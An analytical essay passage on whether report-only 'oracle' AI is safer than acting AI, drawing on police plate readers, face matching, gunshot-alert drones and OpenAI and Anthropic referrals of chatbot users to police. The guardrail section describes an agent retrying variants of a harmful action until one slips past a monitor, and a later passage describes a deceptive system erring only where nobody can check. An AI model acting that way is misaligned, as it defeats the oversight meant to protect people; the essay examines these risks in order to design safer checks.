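Karnofsky's case for tool AI depends on a user who can inspect, question and reject the output. Roseville's dispatchers were close to being such users. They had a photograph of the plate next to the listed number, and comparing seven characters takes seconds and requires no special knowledge. The police department reports that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop.

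The Detroit detectives who arrested Robert Williams had almost ten months to check a face match. The image was too blurry to check easily by looking, and they did not do the harder work of finding out where he had been. The police evidence thus supports Karnofsky's view for outputs that a user can verify quickly, such as a license plate match. It gives little reassurance about a plan based on unfamiliar science, which would be hard to check, as the blurry face was.

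### What a guardrail's mistakes would cost

In LawZero's planned guardrail, Scientist AI only estimates the probability that an action will cause harm, and separate code blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Scientist AI is limited to reporting, but its report may trigger a response without any person involved, like a plate reader connected to a road barrier.

Bengio (2025) argues in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that a guardrail does not need to be an agent, because judging whether an action could hurt people only requires prediction. He accepts that AI can make dangerous errors, and that after a little mistake "maybe somebody dies". His main worry is intentional harm, since getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long period. The police cases do not contradict this priority, but a guardrail that works as intended would still produce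 false positives and misses.

Suppose AI agents at a large company attempt a million actions a day, 100 of which are harmful. A harmful action that goes ahead costs $100,000 on average. The operators can choose between a moderate threshold, which catches 95 percent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the others, and a strict one, which catches 99 percent and wrongly blocks 3 percent. The daily cost depends on how much damage a wrong block does.

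| Setting | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Cost if a wrong block costs $10 | Cost if a wrong block costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 100 | 0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Moderate threshold | 5 | 5,000 | $0.55 million | $1 million |
| Strict threshold | 1 | 30,000 | $0.4 million | $3.1 million |

The guardrail is worth having in every version, although about 98 percent of the actions it blocks at the moderate threshold are harmless. A low positive predictive value is therefore no reason to reject a warning system if a wrong warning costs little. With these numbers, the strict threshold is better only if a wrong block costs less than $16. If a block can delay a hospital's order for blood, the cost may be far higher, and blocking is then no longer the cautious choice.

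The company could ask people to review the blocked actions. At two minutes each, reviewing about 5,100 blocks would take 170 hours a day. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may start to approve actions without reading them carefully. If they released 30 percent of the 95 harmful actions that the guardrail had caught, 28 or 29 would go ahead each day, in addition to the five it had missed. Human review would then reduce wrong blocks but make harmful misses nearly seven times as common.

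Unlike a passing car, an AI agent can also deliberately try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the guardrail, an agent that tries 14 different versions of a harmful action will probably succeed at least once. The operators could shut the agent down after its first blocked attempt, but at the moderate threshold, nearly every agent they shut down would have done nothing wrong. Bengio hopes the predictor will be capable enough to make both kinds of error rare, but he warns that today's monitors are weak and that very powerful agents will eventually overcome them.

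### Where the analogy with police alerts fails

Plate readers and gun detectors are narrow classifiers that recognize characters or shapes, and an ordinary person can usually see their mistakes in a good photograph. A capable oracle might advise a government on a pandemic, and the few people able to check its answer might need weeks, so the police cases probably understate the danger in this respect.

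In another respect, the police evidence overstates the harm an oracle could cause, because police are armed and often in a hurry. Most users of an oracle would not be armed, and some would have time to check its answers. A chemist who receives a wrong prediction about a compound, for example, can test it the next day.

The most important difference is that none of the police systems deceived anyone strategically. Their errors came from bad light, worn plates and old database entries, regardless of whether people were likely to notice them. A deceptive system could give wrong answers only in cases that nobody can check. In the face-matching experiment, volunteers rejected three-quarters of the false matches labeled "same person". They would presumably have rejected far fewer if someone had chosen only pairs of near-identical strangers. The rate at which people catch accidental mistakes therefore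 overstates how often they would catch deliberate ones.

More capable advisers should make fewer mistakes, but people may also trust them more. Suppose an adviser is wrong 10 percent of the time and people follow 40 percent of its wrong answers. That makes four harmful decisions per 100 answers. If a better adviser is wrong 2 percent of the time and people follow 80 percent of its wrong answers, that makes 1.6 harmful decisions per 100. Extra trust cannot cancel the whole improvement in this example, because even if people followed every wrong answer from the better adviser, they would make only two harmful decisions per 100.

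No such ceiling limits how much people use an adviser or what they use it for. If the better adviser answers five times as many questions, the number of harmful decisions doubles from four to eight, though people also get many more correct answers. Institutions might also use it for decisions they would never have left to the weaker system. Falling error rates are therefore good evidence that each answer is safer, but not that total harm will fall.

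### Compared with a system that acts

Defenders of oracles can accept all of this and still hold that reporting is safer than acting. They don't need to show that a reporting-only system is harmless, only that the same system would do more damage if it could act without asking anyone. A simple formula shows when they are right. Let *N* be the number of messages a system sends, *w* the share that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong messages that people act on, and *h* the average harm when they do. Then

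expected harm = *N* × *w* × *a* × *h*.

A machine that carries out its own conclusions has an *a* of 1. If it stopped every car it flagged, it would have stopped every car whose plate was misread in Roseville. If people filter wrong messages as well as the face-matching volunteers did, *a* is about 0.25, and restricting the machine to reporting prevents about three-quarters of the harm. This is a strong argument for the restriction, and the police evidence does not refute it.

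It assumes that *N*, *w* and *h* stay the same. If people tolerate four times as many wrong messages because a human will check them, the advantage is gone. Something like this happens with the partial plate matches that Flock Safety leaves officers to check. A city would be very unlikely to let a machine stop cars by itself based on a partial plate number.

No police department has such a machine, but some alerts now launch drones. Axios' *A police drone might respond to your next 911 call* reported in 2024 that an officer or dispatcher could push a button to send a drone from a rooftop after a license plate alert. A 2025 company announcement, Firehouse's *Flock 911 Aerodome Prompts Drone Launches During 9-1-1 Calls*, describes pilots launching drones during a live emergency call without waiting for a dispatcher. SoundThinking (2025) advertises a drone that launches automatically after a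 ShotSpotter alert. Motorola Solutions says police can set drones to launch when a high-priority call enters the dispatch system.

Police drone launches still usually involve a person. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for police agencies, describes programs in which specialized operators launch and control the drones from a command center. It calls automatic dispatch without human involvement the "next evolution".

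When a ShotSpotter alert launches a drone, an AI output leads to physical action without anyone's permission. Yet a mistaken launch mostly wastes a short flight, while a mistaken message to a dispatcher can send several armed officers to a boy with fireworks. The drone may even prevent harm, since dispatchers in Colorado Springs Police Department's *Drone as a First Responder* program can cancel a call based on the drone's video before an officer arrives. Pilots in that program fly the drones remotely, but an automatically launched drone could help in the same way if someone watched its video.

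SoundThinking says its drones often arrive within one to three minutes. In New York, officers took an average of 3 minutes and 50 seconds to reach the scene of a gunshot alert. At the advertised speed, a drone there would give a dispatcher between 50 seconds and almost three minutes to look before officers arrived. That is enough time to recognize a firework in a boy's hand, but video of an empty street corner does not prove that nobody fired a gun. An unclear picture from above could also make a harmless object look like a weapon and increase dispatch priming.

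Drones also have drawbacks. According to EFF, the digital rights group, police also use them to read license plates from the air, so a drone sent to check one alert may generate others on the way. Evidence of their benefits so far consists largely of claims by vendors and police. A city could test these claims by randomly choosing which gunshot alerts get a drone and comparing how often officers draw their weapons on unarmed people with and without one.

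Drones are an imperfect test of the comparative claim, because flying a camera to a street is a different action from arresting someone there. But they do show that a system's permission to act is a poor measure of its danger unless we also know which actions it may take and what people would do with its message if it could not act.

### When AI companies report their users to police

General-purpose AI is already part of response chains that end with police officers. AI companies scan conversations with their chatbots for threats of violence, and employees pass some of them to the police. Gizmodo described an early version of OpenAI's policy in 2025, under which human reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives more detail:

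1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag a conversation or an account.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on.
3. For a small number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk using structured criteria.
4. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies law enforcement.

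This chain has more human review than most police alert systems, and the reviewers can read a whole conversation. But they cannot see the person or visit the home, and a written threat can be a plan, a joke or part of a story. Users can appeal a ban, but an appeal does little against a referral, because the referral takes effect when the police arrive.

#### The account OpenAI did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a user who had described violent scenarios involving guns. Van Dort writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account but decided that it did not meet the criteria for a police referral. In February 2026, the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight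 Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government, writing that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). The letter says the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now refer the same account. It also says the ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI found a second account after the police released the attacker's name. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police, as reported in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

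Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police would have received it eight months earlier, perhaps without grounds to arrest anyone. But unlike the false alerts, this case shows that human review can filter out correct warnings as well as false ones. When a correct warning stops with a reviewer, nobody who could respond learns of the danger.

#### More than 200 referrals in three months

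OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how the number compared with earlier quarters. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that outsiders cannot check the figure. OpenAI has promised a first safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to including error rates for referrals.

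Two cases from 2026 show how much the effect of a referral depends on what police do with it. In Florida, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described plans to kill his former girlfriend. Local police visited the woman before they arrested him, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. She had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. He later pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years of probation.

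Her screenshots were independent evidence, because they existed whether or not the chatbot conversation was serious. Other parts of the conversation were less reliable. He claimed to own several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer in June after he wrote to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son. OpenAI sent a tip to the FBI, and it reached the state police through Brazil's justice ministry. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, says police acted within three days because they believed he planned to kill the boy by June 20. They found bottles of unidentified substances and a rope with a noose, and said the search had confirmed everything in the tip.

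He spent 54 days in custody. When the BBC reported the case in September, prosecutors had not charged him, and he denied that he had meant to harm his son. The objects could support the suspicion that he was suicidal, but they are weaker evidence that he planned to kill a child. Still, police who waited for better evidence would have been taking an enormous risk with the boy's life.

In both cases, police reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could show whether the chatbot had asked for a story, encouraged the user or tried to calm him down. The dispatcher similarly left out the caller's doubts before police arrested Henry Louis Gates. The company could easily include ChatGPT's replies, since it has the whole conversation.

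#### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic also reports some users of its chatbot, Claude. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases. In one, from August 2026, a San Francisco user claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic called the police almost four days after the messages. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September.

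The other user, a woman in Florida, wrote that she would attack a sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. In a third case, South Korean police visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters and found no dangerous materials (Radar Digital, *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*, 2026).

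Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published the threshold for these reports or said who applies it. Anthropic seems to report users without firmly believing that they are dangerous. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats against the company's staff and offices. Five of the reports concerned conversations with Claude, and the company reported users even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Reporting them may still be reasonable if police learn about those doubts and respond by talking to the user at the door.

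#### Choosing a threshold when the truth stays unknown

A lower threshold catches more attackers but also brings police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose 50 users reveal real plans for an attack in one quarter. With a high threshold, a company makes 200 referrals and finds 40 of the 50. With a lower one, it makes 1,000 referrals and finds 45. The lower threshold therefore adds 795 mistaken referrals, or 159 for each additional attacker found. Many people would accept that tradeoff if a mistaken referral meant a short visit from a polite officer, but far fewer would if it meant weeks in jail.

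These numbers are invented, and a company would have trouble finding the real ones. When police intervene and no attack follows, the company can't tell whether the user never planned one or the referral prevented it, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome that would have tested it. Counting arrests doesn't solve this, since police may arrest someone because of the referral. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as the former girlfriend's screenshots, is a better measure.

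*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also giving ChatGPT a small power to act: it will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. No person has to approve the ending of a chat, whereas a referral passes through human reviewers. As with the drones, the automatic action is still less dangerous than the message, because a user who loses a chat by mistake can start another, while one who meets armed police by mistake may not recover. Ending a chat is also less useful against a determined attacker, as the Tumbler Ridge ban showed.

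### Conditions under which reporting limits harm

The formula *N* × *w* × *a* × *h* shows three ways to make a reporting-only system safer without improving its accuracy. People can reduce the harm of a mistaken response, catch more wrong messages before acting on them, or limit how many messages they have to judge.

**Errors do less harm when people can reverse their response to a report.** A police department can decide in advance, for example, that officers with an unconfirmed alert may follow a car while they wait for confirmation, but may not order the driver out at gunpoint. Similarly, if an oracle recommends a new drug, a laboratory can test it before any patient takes it. This condition protects people even when every reviewer misses the error, so it is the most useful one when nobody can check the answer itself. It fails when the only effective response is drastic, as it may be if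 someone is already shooting.

A check has to finish before the first step that nobody can undo, which often comes later than it seems. Officers can drive toward a school while a reviewer looks at the picture, as long as they get the result before they confront a student. At Kenwood there was enough time, because the reviewers needed about two minutes and the police took 19 to arrive. The Detroit arrest shows that even months are not enough if nobody looks for new evidence.

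A check on an AI system's output catches more mistakes when it uses evidence that does not share the system's errors. If two checks each miss 20 percent of wrong messages and their errors are independent, only 4 percent get past both. If the second check relies on the same blurry image as the first, the share could stay close to 20 percent. Asking an oracle to explain its answer may therefore add little, and a second AI model trained on similar data may repeat the first one's mistake. A measurement, a witness who has not seen the output or a record made for another purpose is a better check.

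**Cancellations that reach everyone.** A correction is useful only if it reaches every person and system that could still act on the original message. This is harder when people copy an answer into emails or another AI system uses it as input. One remedy is to make messages expire unless someone renews them, as Flock Safety's chief executive proposed for hot-list entries. Then, even if a cancellation is lost, the original message eventually expires and can no longer prompt an armed response. The expiry time has to suit the danger, because a correct warning about a missing child should not lapse overnight.

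The volume of messages should be limited because reviewers can check only so many carefully. Oakland's plate readers produced an alert about every 29 seconds in 2025. If a proper check took three minutes, the city would need at least seven people on duty at all times just to check alerts. A department without those people should raise the threshold for alerts or restrict them to the most serious crimes. Otherwise, its officers will have to decide while driving which alerts to ignore.

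A limit also means that some correct warnings never go out, so the number of reviewers should depend on how much harm staying silent could do. OpenAI's referrals for violence came to a little over two a day in the third quarter of 2026, few enough for police to look into each one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of the year, or about 700 a day. If referrals for violence reached that volume, someone would have to sort them before any officer investigated, and could miss a real threat.
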